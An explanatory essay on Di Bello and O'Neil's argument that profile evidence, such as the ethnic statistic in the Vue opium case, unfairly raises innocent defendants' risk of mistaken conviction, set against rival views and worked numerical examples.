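# Di Bello and O'Neil on profile evidence, fairness and mistaken convictions

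## What profile evidence is, and earlier objections to it

Profile evidence is statistical evidence that people with a certain trait commit a certain type of crime more often than other people do. A prosecutor can offer it against a defendant who has the trait, which might be an ethnicity, a criminal record, a bad childhood or a gene. American courts often keep such evidence from juries, and many scholars feel that it has no place in a trial but have had trouble explaining why. In *Profile Evidence, Fairness, and the Risks of Mistaken Convictions* (2020), Di Bello and O'Neil argued that it is unfair because it exposes innocent people who fit the profile to a higher risk of mistaken conviction than other innocent defendants face. Marcello Di Bello is a philosopher who works on probability and legal proof, and Collin O'Neil is a moral philosopher.

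### The Vue case

Their leading example is the real trial of Neng Vue and Lee Vue, brothers of Hmong descent who had come from Laos in 1979 and lived in the Twin Cities of Minnesota. In the autumn of 1992, police watched the delivery of a package from Thailand to an apartment building in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, some 235 miles from the brothers' home. The package contained baskets with raw opium woven into them. Officers arrested the brothers as they left the apartment. The package lay unopened in the hallway. The brothers said that they had rented the apartment for a third brother and two of his friends, that the friends had arranged the delivery, and that they themselves knew nothing about any opium.

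At trial Michael O'Hara, a customs supervisor, testified that the opium trade in the Twin Cities mainly involved Hmong people. When the prosecutor asked for a percentage, he estimated 95. The jury convicted both brothers on three drug charges and a firearms charge. The Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit reversed the convictions. In *United States of America v. Neng Vue*, Judge Morris Sheppard Arnold (1994) found the evidence sufficient to support them, but could not rule out that O'Hara's testimony had swayed the jury. He wrote that the testimony had invited jurors to weigh the brothers' "racial and cultural background", though "formal equality before the law is the bedrock of our legal system."

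Di Bello and O'Neil add that Hmong people made up 6 percent of the area's population, a figure that does not appear in the opinion. The 95 percent figure deserves some suspicion because it was one official's estimate and covered the cases that O'Hara's office had identified or investigated. An office that looks for parcels going to Hmong addresses will tend to find Hmong smugglers. Di Bello and O'Neil don't dispute the number, because they want to know whether using it would be wrong even if it were accurate.

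### Definition and examples

Di Bello and O'Neil define incriminating profile evidence as a positive, nonaccidental statistical correlation between having some property and committing a type of crime. The correlation is with burglary in general, for example, not with the burglary of a particular house on a particular night. The word "nonaccidental" excludes flukes. Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026), in *Profiling vs. Case-Specific Evidence*, give the example of someone who walks down a sidewalk where everyone else is dealing drugs. That person fits the description "on the drug dealer sidewalk", but the description has only an incidental link to dealing.

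The 2020 paper has three examples besides the Vue statistic:

- **Prior Burglary:** someone with a burglary conviction is 125 times more likely to commit burglary than someone in the general population.
- **Bad Environment:** of men who grew up in broken homes, are addicted to drugs and have no job, 20 percent go on to commit serious violence, against 0.1 percent of the general population.
- **Warrior Gene:** carriers of the low-activity version of a gene called MAOA are twice as likely to behave violently, aggressively and antisocially as carriers of the high-activity version.

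Di Bello and O'Neil use the Warrior Gene example to argue that profile evidence troubles us not only because the usual profiles pick out people who already suffer discrimination. They find that the example provokes the same resistance, even though MAOA carriers are not a recognisable social group. This is an intuition, not a survey result, and a reader who is untroubled by the example will find the rest of the argument less pressing.

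### How far a profile should move a jury

The probative value of a piece of evidence is how far it should change the probability of guilt. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio: the probability of the evidence if the defendant is guilty, divided by its probability if the defendant is innocent. Bayes' theorem, in its odds form, gives the rule for using it:

odds of guilt afterwards = likelihood ratio × odds of guilt beforehand

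In Vue the evidence is that the defendant is Hmong. If the defendant is guilty, the probability of this evidence is 95 percent, the Hmong share of smugglers. If the defendant is innocent, it is about 6 percent, because smugglers are so rare that the Hmong share of innocent people is almost the same as the Hmong share of the whole population. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.06, or about 16. If the package alone leaves a jury at even odds, learning that the defendant is Hmong moves the odds to 16 to 1, a probability of guilt of about 94 percent. Di Bello and colleagues run the same calculation, round the ratio down to 15 and get 93 percent, but then deny that such figures bear on the guilt of a particular defendant at all.

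Di Bello and O'Neil give a much larger figure, writing that a Hmong person in the area is 297 times more likely to be trafficking drugs than someone who is not Hmong. This is the rate of smuggling among Hmong people divided by the rate among everyone else, (0.95/0.06)/(0.05/0.94). It would be the right multiplier in an unusual case with exactly two suspects, one Hmong and one not, and other evidence that pointed equally at both. The odds that the Hmong suspect was guilty would then go from even to 297 to 1, a probability of 99.7 percent. When the jury learns only that a lone defendant is Hmong, the multiplier is 16.

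### What complaint is left?

Sixteen is still a lot, and the law presumes in favour of evidence that helps the fact finder (the jury or judge who decides on guilt) to reach the right verdict. The familiar worries about profiles are that jurors might misuse them, either by giving the statistic more weight than it deserves or by convicting someone for being a certain kind of person. Di Bello and O'Neil set these worries aside by assuming that the correlation is reliable and that the jurors are free of prejudice and weigh it correctly. They then ask what complaint, if any, the defendant still has.

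Profile evidence can't be objectionable just because it is statistical. When a defendant's DNA matches a sample from a crime scene, the match means little until an expert tells the jury how rare the genetic profile is, and nobody objects to that statistic. Courts have gone further. In *Statistical Evidence*, Enoch and Fisher (2013) point to *Turner v. United States* (1970), in which the Supreme Court let a jury infer that a defendant's heroin was smuggled from the fact that more than 98 percent of heroin in the country was. Eyewitnesses also have error rates, even when the jury isn't told what they are.

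Profile evidence also can't be objectionable just because it relies on a generalisation about people like the defendant. Prosecutors routinely prove that a defendant had just fought with the victim, and that fact counts against the defendant only because people who have fought with someone are more likely than others to kill that person.

According to Di Bello and O'Neil, a better answer should show how profile evidence wrongs the defendant, at least an innocent one, and should apply to every kind of profile. The second requirement sets aside some good objections that apply only to certain profiles. Using an ethnic profile may send a demeaning message in a society with a history of racial stereotypes, and using an old conviction may be unjust to someone who has already served the sentence, but neither objection applies to the man in Bad Environment.

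### The deterrence objection

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, focus on how statistical evidence affects people deciding whether to break the law. They adapt an argument that the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico had made about character evidence. The threat of punishment deters people only to the extent that committing the crime raises their chance of being punished. Suppose John is outside a stadium, deciding whether to buy a ticket or sneak in. If 98 percent of the crowd have sneaked in, and courts will convict on that figure, he can expect to be convicted either way, so the threat of punishment gives him no reason to buy a ticket. Profile evidence has a somewhat similar effect, because people already have the trait when they decide whether to commit the crime, and the statistic will count against them whatever they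 choose.

Enoch and colleagues acknowledge complications in their argument. Admitting prior offences weakens the incentive for people with a record not to reoffend, but strengthens everyone else's incentive not to acquire one. The argument also seems to apply to evidence of motive, which few people want to exclude.

Di Bello and O'Neil reply, first, that the incentive disappears only where the statistic is enough, or nearly enough, to convict on its own, as in John's case. A profile is far weaker. Suppose that before any other evidence a Hmong resident has one chance in ten thousand of being the smuggler. A profile with a likelihood ratio of 16 raises this to about one in six hundred. The prosecutor still needs a package or a witness, and those are easier to find against someone who committed the crime. The profile might also strengthen the incentive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that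 admitting the profile raises a man's chance of conviction from 40 to 45 percent if he commits the crime and from 1 to 2 percent if he doesn't. The gap between the two chances, which is what deters him, grows from 39 percentage points to 43.

Their other reply is that if the state owes anyone effective deterrence, it owes it to the general public, and a defendant has no special standing to demand it. This reply will persuade only those who already believe that profile evidence wrongs defendants. Enoch and colleagues were only trying to find some reason for the law to treat statistical evidence more cautiously than other kinds, and a reason that concerns the public is enough for that.

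### The autonomy objection

Other critics do focus on the defendant. David Wasserman argued in 1991 that inferring what someone did from how often similar people do it fails to respect that person's autonomy or individuality. Amit Pundik argues in *Freedom and Generalisation* (2017) that the practice is contradictory, because a court that relies on such a generalisation must suppose that something determined the defendant's behaviour, while a court that holds the defendant culpable must suppose that he or she was free to determine it. Pundik's *Predictive Evidence and Unpredictable Freedom* (2020) makes the bolder claim that criminal courts implicitly assume that a free action has no probability at all, so a statistic has nothing to estimate.

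Most writers on the subject have not accepted this objection, since predicting an act seems compatible with regarding it as free. I can be nearly sure that a lifelong vegetarian will refuse the steak, and the refusal is still her choice. The bolder version of the objection avoids this problem by denying that free acts have probabilities, but then it is hard to see what use motive evidence could be in a criminal trial.

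Di Bello and O'Neil think that a different reading of Wasserman deserves a proper answer, namely that the jury treats the defendant merely as a member of a group. They reply that we can use accurate generalisations and still treat people as individuals, provided we stay open to signs that a particular person is an exception. An employer who rejects an applicant over a criminal record, and refuses to look at the years of trustworthy work since, fails to do this. At trial, by contrast, defendants can bring evidence that sets them apart from the group, and the jury has to consider it. Di Bello and O'Neil allow that someone in the Vues' position may be reluctant to win an acquittal by distancing himself from his own community, but they doubt that the same applies in Prior Burglary or Bad Environment. Their reply assumes that the defence can find and present the distinguishing facts, which a poor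 defendant with an overworked lawyer may well be unable to do.

The philosopher Sarah Moss offers a version of the objection that this reply does not defeat. She accepts that jurors can use a profile while remaining alert to exceptions, but argues that such jurors cannot *know* that the defendant is guilty, and that conviction requires knowledge. Di Bello and O'Neil treat this as a possible rival to their own view. They think an important difference is that, on their account, profile evidence wrongs innocent defendants even when the jury acquits.

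### The case for admitting profiles

Resistance to profile evidence may be a mistake. The standard argument for excluding evidence of a defendant's past misconduct is that it is usually irrelevant or that jurors will overreact to it. Redmayne (2003), in *The Relevance of Bad Character*, uses psychological research and data on reoffending to question that argument. The factor of 125 in Prior Burglary is hard to call irrelevant. Redmayne later doubted that anyone could find a reason to exclude such evidence that would not also exclude evidence of motive. Picinali (2015), in *Base-rates of negative traits*, considers the more uncomfortable case of statistics about groups that already face discrimination, and concludes that morality does not require criminal courts to disregard them.

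Krauss (2020), in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, goes furthest, arguing that statistical evidence should be able to support a conviction by itself. Few would agree, but he is right that when courts reject sound evidence, verdicts become less accurate, which harms victims, their families and the victims of future crimes. Di Bello and O'Neil grant the sceptics that profiles can be strong evidence of guilt, so they need an objection serious enough to justify rejecting profiles despite this harm.

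### Profiles and prior crimes in US law

Federal courts exclude much of this evidence on several grounds. Rules 401 and 402 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bar irrelevant evidence. Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence when the danger of unfair prejudice, or of confusing or misleading the jury, substantially outweighs its probative value. Arnold cited all three rules in Vue, along with the Fifth Amendment's guarantees of due process and equal protection.

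Rule 404(b) bars a prosecutor from using another crime to show that the defendant has a certain character and acted on it this time. Di Bello and O'Neil mistakenly attribute this ban to Rule 403. A prior conviction may still be admitted for other purposes, such as proving motive, intent, knowledge or identity. Bavli (2023), in *Character Evidence as a Conduit for Implicit Bias*, writes that the exceptions "have all but swallowed the rule."

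Profiles unrelated to ethnicity have drawn objections too. Jules Epstein's *"He Fit The Profile" Is Problematic Trial Proof* (Temple Law, 2018) describes the murder trial of James Wells, at which the government offered an expert on the psychology of people who commit multiple murders at work. The jury could then consider whether Wells fitted the profile. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit ordered a new trial, quoting Chief Justice John Roberts: "Our law punishes people for what they do, not who they are." That court allows profile testimony only for limited purposes, such as providing background or rebutting a defendant's claim that he doesn't resemble the typical offender.

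The Ninth Circuit says that criminal profiles have low probative value and are inherently prejudicial. Better statistics and a more careful jury would resolve that objection. The constitutional objection in Vue would remain, but it concerns ethnicity, so a former burglar or someone with a gene associated with crime could hardly invoke it.

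## The right to an equal risk of mistaken conviction

Every trial system convicts some innocent people, and an innocent defendant can't demand zero risk of mistaken conviction, because only ending prosecution would achieve that. But Di Bello and O'Neil argue that an innocent defendant can demand that the risk not be excessive, and that it be no higher than the risk other innocent defendants face on comparable charges. Their objection to profile evidence rests on the second demand, which is much harder to defend than the first.

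### Due protection

The risk of mistaken conviction is the probability that a court will convict a defendant, given that the defendant is innocent. Lawmakers raise or lower this risk through the rules they choose about how much proof a conviction requires, how many jurors must agree, and what evidence the jury may hear. Lowering the risk usually has drawbacks. Public defenders must be paid, and a stricter standard of proof frees more guilty people, some of whom will commit further crimes. Di Bello and O'Neil accept the standard view that convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. Given that weighting, they count a risk as excessive if lawmakers could reduce it further and the drawbacks of doing so would be justified. They call the right not to face an excessive risk "due protection".

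Due protection doesn't give everyone the same risk of mistaken conviction. A mistaken conviction for murder is worse than one for petty theft, so it can be worth using more resources to prevent it, and a defendant charged with petty theft may end up at higher risk. Di Bello and O'Neil don't consider this unfair, because that defendant also has less to lose. They therefore compare only defendants whose charges are about equally serious.

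Protecting some defendants from mistaken conviction can also burden society more than protecting others who face the same charge. A poor defendant who speaks no English needs an interpreter as well as a lawyer. If members of one group reoffend more often than other people, mistakenly acquitting a guilty member of that group leads to more crime. Due protection would let the state leave these defendants at greater risk of mistaken conviction, which Di Bello and O'Neil think would be wrong.

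### Six jurors or twelve

Their test case concerns education. Among guilty people who go free, those without a college education tend to commit more further crimes than graduates. Due protection could therefore allow a lower standard of proof for non-graduates. Some readers will object only because they think the standard of proof should never vary, so Di Bello and O'Neil change the example. In the new version, everyone faces the same standard of proof, but non-graduates get six jurors and graduates get twelve. If six jurors are easier to persuade than twelve, an innocent non-graduate runs a higher risk of conviction than an innocent graduate on the same charge, which seems unfair.

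Due protection can't explain the non-graduates' complaint that graduates have more protection, because by hypothesis non-graduates already have all the protection that is worth its cost. Cutting all juries to six wouldn't satisfy everyone either, because graduates cost little to protect, so due protection entitles them to twelve jurors. To respect both rights, the state would have to give non-graduates more protection than they could claim if there were no graduates.

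Another candidate is the right to equal consideration, which Di Bello and O'Neil find in the work of Ronald Dworkin and T. M. Scanlon. A state violates this right when it can defend a distribution of risks only by supposing that some defendants' interest in avoiding mistaken conviction matters less than others' comparable interest. For example, it would violate the right by giving one group more protection than is worth the cost and another group exactly as much as is worth the cost. The six-juror rule need not violate it, because lawmakers can care equally about graduates and non-graduates and still find that one group costs more to protect.

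Di Bello and O'Neil also rule out two simpler explanations of the unfairness. Non-graduates aren't complaining merely about having a different procedure. If six jurors who had to be unanimous were exactly as likely to convict on any given evidence as twelve jurors voting by majority, and nobody intended an insult, non-graduates would have no complaint. The unfairness doesn't come from sorting people crudely either. An older woman without a degree may be unlikely to reoffend, and could object that the rule ignores this. But if lawmakers entered everything they knew about each defendant into the best available algorithm, and it assigned the jurors, non-graduates would still be more likely to get six. Di Bello and O'Neil think they would still have a complaint.

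Di Bello and O'Neil conclude that innocent defendants have a right not to face a higher risk of mistaken conviction than other innocent defendants on comparable charges. They call this a right to "equal protection", but the name does not refer to the Fourteenth Amendment.

This is a lot to rest on an intuition about an imaginary rule, particularly since states accept unequal risks in other areas to save money. People in remote villages wait longer for an ambulance, and few would say that this violates their rights. Perhaps convictions are different because the state imposes them on people, in a proceeding that is supposed to treat everyone equally. Readers who find that difference unimportant will have little reason to accept anything beyond due protection and equal consideration.

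### Whose estimate of the risk, and whose right?

Di Bello and O'Neil use the risk of mistaken conviction that a reasonable person would estimate from the available evidence. A purely objective notion of risk wouldn't work, because if trials are deterministic, each innocent defendant is already certain to be convicted or certain to be acquitted, and no rule of evidence could make those risks equal. A purely subjective notion would be too easy to satisfy, since lawmakers could equalise the risks by refusing to look at the figures. David Wasserman had argued something similar about lotteries, whose fairness doesn't depend on whether the winning ticket was already physically determined.

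Di Bello and O'Neil's reasonable person is a lawmaker, meaning a legislator or an appellate judge who sets precedents. Lawmakers choose the rules before any particular crime or trial, so what matters is the ex ante risk. They know that some defendants will be innocent, what types of people may be defendants, what kinds of evidence exist, and how prosecutors and juries are likely to behave. They don't know who will be on trial or what happened at the scene. Once trials begin, some innocent defendants will face more damning evidence than others, and nobody can correct this without knowing who is innocent. But lawmakers can correct an inequality in ex ante risk, because they need only know that a category may contain innocent people.

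In *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness*, Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2024) suggest thinking of the trial of an innocent person as the toss of a weighted coin that occasionally lands on "convict". Real trials aren't coin tosses, but this may be the best model the designers of the trial system can give. The system satisfies equal protection if it uses the same coin for every innocent defendant, rather than one weighted more heavily towards "convict" for one group.

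Only innocent people have this right, since a guilty defendant runs no risk of *mistaken* conviction. In practice, lawmakers must extend the same protection to everyone because they can't tell who is innocent. Di Bello and O'Neil are less confident that guilty defendants have a similar right to equal chances of escaping conviction, and they leave that question open.

The right also belongs to people as defendants, whose interests may conflict with their interests as citizens. If guilty non-graduates mostly harm other non-graduates, innocent non-graduates might be safer overall under a rule that made non-graduates easier to convict, because the reduction in crime could outweigh the added risk in court. Di Bello and O'Neil reply that the trial is a separate stage, and that the state must justify its rules to the people who have reached it. They draw on the philosopher Johann Frick's test of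 whether a scheme is justifiable to each person at every stage. Suppose a lottery picks ten patients out of a hundred for deadly experiments in order to save the other ninety. All hundred might have reason to favour the lottery before the draw, but afterwards it is very hard to justify to the ten.

The reply must mean only that the state can't excuse an *unequal* risk by telling innocent defendants that they benefited from it before their arrest. It can't mean that only defendants' interests count at trial. Any innocent defendant would be better off with a stricter standard of proof, and due protection allows the state to refuse one because of the burden on everyone else. Di Bello and O'Neil do concede that a group's higher relative risk might be acceptable if it were the only way to lower that group's absolute risk, but profile evidence isn't such a case.

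### The argument against profile evidence

Now take a trial system that bars profile evidence, and suppose that lawmakers decide to admit it. The argument goes as follows:

1. Prosecutors will take advantage of the change, because they generally present the evidence of guilt that they have.
2. They can use a profile only against defendants who fit it. Against a man who fits Bad Environment, the chance that they will use it depends on whether the statistic exists, whether they find it and whether they choose to present it. Against a man who doesn't fit, the chance is zero.
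3. Lawmakers can foresee this difference, and it applies to innocent defendants as well as guilty ones.
4. Juries are rationally calibrated, which means that they are more likely to convict when the total evidence is more probative of guilt.
5. Admitting the profile therefore raises the risk of mistaken conviction for innocent people who fit it, and for no other innocent people.
6. Other things being equal, those who fit now face a higher risk than other innocent defendants on comparable charges. This violates their right to equal protection.

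The inequality arises because the jurors give the profile the weight it deserves. The fourth step assumes that a profile is probative of guilt, which Di Bello and colleagues deny.

The last step also needs the qualification "other things being equal". If the people who fit a profile started with a lower risk of mistaken conviction than everyone else, admitting the profile evidence might narrow the gap. Di Bello and O'Neil answer that there is no reason to expect profiles to correct existing inequalities systematically, and that many profiles pick out people who already have worse lawyers. This is plausible for Bad Environment, but less obviously so for Warrior Gene.

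Inequalities on different charges do not cancel out either. Suppose one group is more likely to steal cars and another to steal motorcycles. Profile evidence might leave the two groups with the same overall risk of mistaken conviction for vehicle theft. But an innocent member of the first group on trial for stealing a car would still be worse off than an innocent member of the second group on the same charge, and would have grounds for complaint.

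A numerical example, not taken from the paper, shows how the risk rises. Juries convict when the odds of guilt reach 19 to 1, a probability of 95 percent. One in ten innocent defendants who fit a certain profile, and one in ten who don't, face other evidence that puts the odds of guilt at 2 to 1. For the rest, the other evidence puts the odds below even. Without the profile evidence, juries acquit them all.

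Suppose the prosecution now introduces the profile, which has a likelihood ratio of 10. For a defendant who fits it, odds of 2 to 1 become 20 to 1, and the jury convicts. Odds that were below even remain below 10 to 1, and the jury acquits. The risk of mistaken conviction rises from 0 to 10 percent for innocent people who fit the profile and stays at 0 for those who don't.

On the same numbers, excluding the profile leads juries to acquit guilty people. If the odds are accurate, there are twenty guilty people for every innocent one among defendants who fit the profile and face the stronger evidence. So if 1,000 innocent defendants fit the profile, admitting it leads juries to convict 100 of them, along with 2,000 guilty people who would otherwise go free. A legal system that convicts at odds of 19 to 1 already accepts about that proportion of mistaken convictions among its closest cases.

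Di Bello and O'Neil base their objection entirely on equal protection, and they allow that other considerations can override it. They don't claim that the resulting risk would be excessive, and they accept that lawmakers could admit profiles while giving everyone's interests equal consideration. In *Classification Parity, Causal Equal Protection and Algorithmic Fairness*, Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi describe violations of their later, causal version of the principle as unfair *pro tanto*, meaning that the unfairness counts against a practice but may be outweighed, for instance by a loss of accuracy. Neither work gives a way to decide how many mistaken acquittals would be too many.

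### Profiles that help the defendant

A profile can also count in a defendant's favour. A graduate might want the jury to hear that graduates rarely commit the crime in question. This use of a profile may still be open to objection, even though it seems that the evidence can only help innocent people.

One problem is that if every defendant with a clean record says so, jurors may guess that a defendant who doesn't mention the subject has a criminal record. Allowing helpful profile evidence would then do the same damage to that defendant as allowing incriminating profile evidence. A judge could tell the jury to infer nothing from the silence, as judges already do when a defendant chooses not to testify.

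Even if that instruction worked perfectly, Di Bello and O'Neil think innocent non-graduates would still have a complaint, because equal protection concerns the difference between their risk and that of graduates. Their own risk would be unchanged, but the graduates' risk would now be lower. Excluding the evidence would remove this difference only by putting graduates at greater risk, without making anyone else safer. Philosophers call this levelling down, and many regard it as a reason to doubt that equality matters in itself.

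Di Bello and O'Neil accept that a comparative right can require levelling down, but they suggest that the right should probably give way here. Due protection calls for any reduction in risk whose benefits outweigh its harms. Helpful profiles would lead to some mistaken acquittals, but there is no reason to expect more of them than courts already tolerate from other defence evidence. So graduates may have a due-protection claim to present the statistic, and that claim arguably prevails, even though the result is unfair to non-graduates. Di Bello and O'Neil also mention a milder view, on which equality is required only when it doesn't conflict with anyone else's non-comparative rights. On that view, admitting helpful profiles might not violate equal protection. Incriminating profiles raise no such conflict, because no innocent defendant needs them for protection.

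This concession may be larger than it looks, because a statistic that incriminates one group usually helps everyone outside it. In Vue, a defendant who was not Hmong could have pointed out that non-Hmong people made up 94 percent of the population but committed only 5 percent of the opium smuggling. That gives a likelihood ratio of 0.05/0.94, which cuts the odds of guilt about nineteenfold. If courts let defendants but not prosecutors use the figure, a Hmong defendant is no worse off than before, but a large gap in risk opens between that defendant and everyone else. Defence use of the statistic could therefore bring back most of the inequality that Di Bello and O'Neil wanted to keep out of court.

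### Does equal risk matter in itself?

A referee for the 2020 paper raised a case in which there will only ever be one trial, and lawmakers know who the defendant is. If they admit a profile against that person, no other innocent defendant has a lower risk of mistaken conviction, so they violate no right to equal protection. Di Bello and O'Neil concede that if using the profile still seems objectionable, their account can't explain why. They add that the complaint would surely be stronger if there were a second defendant whom the profile didn't fit. That may be true, but a reader who objects just as much in the one-trial case has reason to think that the basic wrong isn't comparative. Jorgensen, in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* (2021), defends a right to a fair distribution of the burdens and benefits of the rule of law, which forbids the state to make some people bear the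 burden of other people's crimes. That right may explain the objection better, since it doesn't require a second defendant.

In *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), the philosopher Robert Long challenges the importance of equal error rates more directly, arguing that equal false positive rates are not a measure of fairness. Long doesn't discuss Di Bello and O'Neil by name, but his argument bears on theirs because a mistaken conviction is a false positive. In one of his examples, a professor grades two sections of a class by the same fallible criteria. One section happens to have better papers, so the rates of grading error differ. A student would have no valid complaint about this, because the same paper would have received the same grade in the other section.

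Di Bello and O'Neil agree about the student, but reply that equal protection concerns the risk to each individual, not the rate of error in a group. Moving the student to the other section would not change how the professor grades the paper. But an innocent man who fits Bad Environment has good reason to wish he didn't, because the jury would then have less evidence against him.

They acknowledge that the reply leaves some uncertainty about which individuals to compare. Suppose that an algorithm predicts crime from low income, and that discrimination in hiring keeps a minority's incomes low. Members of the minority face no higher risk of a mistaken classification than other people on the same income, but they do face a higher risk if we let income vary along with minority status. The 2020 definition of equal protection doesn't settle which comparison is right.

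Long's positive view poses a more serious challenge. On that view, fairness means giving people's interests their proper weight, and a decision procedure does this through the threshold it uses. In the numerical illustration, the same threshold of 19 to 1 applied to every defendant. The innocent people who fitted the profile faced a higher risk of mistaken conviction only because there was more evidence against them.

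The juror example doesn't refute this position. Six jurors are easier to persuade than twelve, so evidence that would convict a non-graduate might not convict a graduate. Someone who thinks the same evidence should give everyone the same chance of conviction can object to the six-juror rule and still admit profiles. This principle also explains why different juries would be unobjectionable if they were equally likely to convict on any given evidence. Di Bello and O'Neil need a case in which everyone faces the same threshold for conviction, the evidence is sound and the unequal risk still seems unfair. Their clearest such cases are the profiles themselves, which the argument was meant to explain.

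They can still argue that the two cases are similar. Instead of giving non-graduates smaller juries, the state could tell every jury that non-graduates commit more crime. Either way, a witness statement and a fingerprint that would not have been enough to convict a graduate might now be enough to convict an innocent non-graduate. A defender of profiles has to say that only the smaller jury wrongs this person, because the statistic is a reason to think that the person is guilty. An innocent defendant may find this a weak justification.

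## How profile evidence differs from other evidence

The argument from unequal risk might seem to rule out eyewitness testimony and evidence of motive too, which few people want to keep from juries. An innocent man who looks like the burglar faces a risk that other innocent people don't, and so does the innocent heir of a murdered millionaire. Di Bello and O'Neil therefore need to show that profiles are different. Their answer depends on what lawmakers can know before a crime takes place.

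### Who can be sure of not matching?

Lawmakers know before any particular burglary that a prosecutor could not use Prior Burglary against a man with no criminal record. They don't know in advance whom eyewitness evidence will fit, because the next witness might describe a tall man with red hair or a short bald man. The same is true of trace evidence, such as DNA or fingerprints from a crime scene, because anyone could match a sample by coincidence or through an analyst's mistake.

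Motive evidence is hard to distinguish from profile evidence, and Redmayne doubted that any reason for excluding evidence of past crimes would leave motive evidence admissible. Like a profile, a motive counts only against defendants who fit a description. But nobody fits the description "fought with the victim" until there is a victim. Di Bello and O'Neil point out that any innocent person could have a motive to murder someone, and that this motive would become incriminating if somebody killed that person. So motive evidence, like trace and eyewitness evidence, can mistakenly incriminate any innocent person, whether or not a conviction follows, while a profile can mistakenly incriminate only the people who fit it.

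This distinction doesn't depend on statistics. Figures on how rare a genetic profile is, or how often people who fight go on to kill, help the jury judge the strength of the evidence, but they don't make anyone immune to it.

How sharply profile evidence differs from other evidence depends on how broadly we describe each kind. Evidence of a narrowly described motive can't incriminate everyone. Lawmakers know in advance, for example, that a man who has never married can't be suspected of killing his wife for her money. And profile evidence, if we describe it broadly enough, can incriminate almost anyone, since one profile might link young men with assault and another might link accountants with embezzlement. Di Bello and O'Neil can answer the point about accountants, because they compare defendants on the same type of charge. They could also reply that the bachelor might have a motive to kill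 a neighbour or business partner instead. That is probably true, but then the defence of motive evidence depends on whether the various motives for murder, taken together, expose everyone to suspicion about equally.

### Before the crime or after it

The contrast also depends on when lawmakers compare the two kinds of evidence. At birth nobody has a burglary conviction and anybody might acquire one, so Prior Burglary would then look much like a motive. Di Bello and O'Neil reply that lawmakers make the comparison before particular trials, not behind a veil of ignorance that hides how people's lives have gone. Lawmakers can know who already has a record, but not who will have quarrelled with the next murder victim.

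An associate editor at *Ethics* suggested to Di Bello and O'Neil that people who had a fair opportunity to avoid fitting a profile can't complain about the extra risk. They admit that they have no argument against this, but they think that recognising innocent defendants as equals means disregarding most, perhaps all, of their past choices, including crimes they have already been punished for. They are less sure about someone who chose to associate with a criminal organisation.

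Moving the comparison to a later time causes the opposite problem. Suppose a burglar leaves a size 10 footprint. From then on, the only innocent people it can incriminate are those who wear size 10. Equal protection would then seem to forbid footprint evidence, which is absurd. Di Bello and colleagues later raised this objection themselves and responded by limiting the principle to protected or socially salient traits, such as race, gender and class. This exempts footprints, but it also exempts profiles based on the MAOA gene, so they give up the claim that every kind of profile is unfair.

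The 2020 paper contains a reply that doesn't require this sacrifice. Before the crime, any shoe size might turn out to be incriminating, so a rule that admits footprints puts everyone at risk. People with common sizes will match more footprints, but each match is weaker evidence against them, just as a match to a common DNA profile is weaker than a match to a rare one.

This reply meets the objection if the moment before the crime is the right time to assess the risk. The innocent man in size 10 shoes may not see why it is, since by the time of his trial he is worse off than a man in size 9. The best answer to him is that lawmakers who admitted footprints did not know whom they were putting at a disadvantage, whereas lawmakers who admit burglary records know what sort of person will bear the risk.

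### The gatecrashers

Legal theorists have argued since the 1970s about a case called Gatecrasher, which resembles the example of John outside the stadium. A camera shows a thousand people in a stadium, but the organisers sold only fifty tickets, so 95 percent of the crowd must have sneaked in. Any given spectator is very likely to be guilty, yet it seems wrong to convict one on that basis. Di Bello and O'Neil say their argument doesn't apply to Gatecrasher, because anyone could end up at an event where most of those present commit a crime.

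Di Bello and O'Neil don't provide a single explanation for Gatecrasher and profiles, and they concede that readers who regard the two as the same problem will want one. They note in reply that the established intuition about Gatecrasher is only that the figure isn't enough for a conviction, which doesn't imply that the jury shouldn't hear it. If a guard also saw a spectator climbing the fence, few people would mind the jury learning how few tickets the organisers had sold. With the Hmong statistic, many people object even when there is plenty of other evidence, so there is some reason to treat the cases differently.

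Di Bello has a separate argument against convicting on naked statistical evidence, meaning a bare figure like the one in Gatecrasher. He argues that the likelihood ratio of such evidence is unknown, so nobody can work out the risk of mistaken conviction, which may be too high. *Decision-theoretic and risk-based approaches to naked statistical evidence* (2020) replies that the argument works only in a rather narrow context and, if correct, would also apply to eyewitness evidence.

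### Does correct weighing even out the risks?

Evidence that can incriminate anyone may still incriminate some innocent people more often than others. Di Bello and O'Neil cite a 2001 meta-analysis by Meissner and Brigham, in which white eyewitnesses were 56 percent more likely than black eyewitnesses to misidentify an innocent black suspect. This figure compares white and black witnesses, not white and black suspects. To get an inequality between defendants, Di Bello and O'Neil also assume that white witnesses incriminate black defendants more often than black witnesses incriminate white defendants. People in high-crime areas face a greater risk because witnesses see them near crime scenes more often. Laboratories also differ in their standards, so some defendants face a higher risk of a false DNA match.

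Di Bello and O'Neil argue that these differences shouldn't lead to different risks of mistaken conviction. The chance that evidence will incriminate an innocent person is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. The higher this chance is, the lower the ratio, and the less weight a rational jury gives the evidence. So if witnesses wrongly pick out some people more often, each identification of those people is less likely to lead to a conviction.

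A made-up example shows how well this works. Juries again convict when the odds of guilt reach 19 to 1. A witness incriminates an innocent member of group A with probability 0.2, an innocent member of group B with probability 0.1, and a guilty member of either group with probability 0.8. A tenth of the innocent people in each group face other evidence that is fairly strong. For the rest, the other evidence puts the odds of guilt below 2 to 1, too low for a witness's testimony to lead to a conviction.

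| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of the testimony | 4 | 8 |
| Risk of mistaken conviction if the strong evidence gives odds of 5 to 1 | 2% | 1% |
| Risk of mistaken conviction if the strong evidence gives odds of 3 to 1 | 0% | 1% |

If the other evidence puts the odds of guilt at 5 to 1, the testimony raises them to 20 to 1 for an A and 40 to 1 for a B. The jury convicts both, so the discount doesn't help the As, who run twice the Bs' risk of mistaken conviction. If the other evidence puts the odds at 3 to 1, the testimony raises them to 12 to 1 for an A and 24 to 1 for a B. The jury then convicts only the Bs, although witnesses misidentify them half as often. The jurors weigh the evidence correctly in every case, but the risks are never equal.

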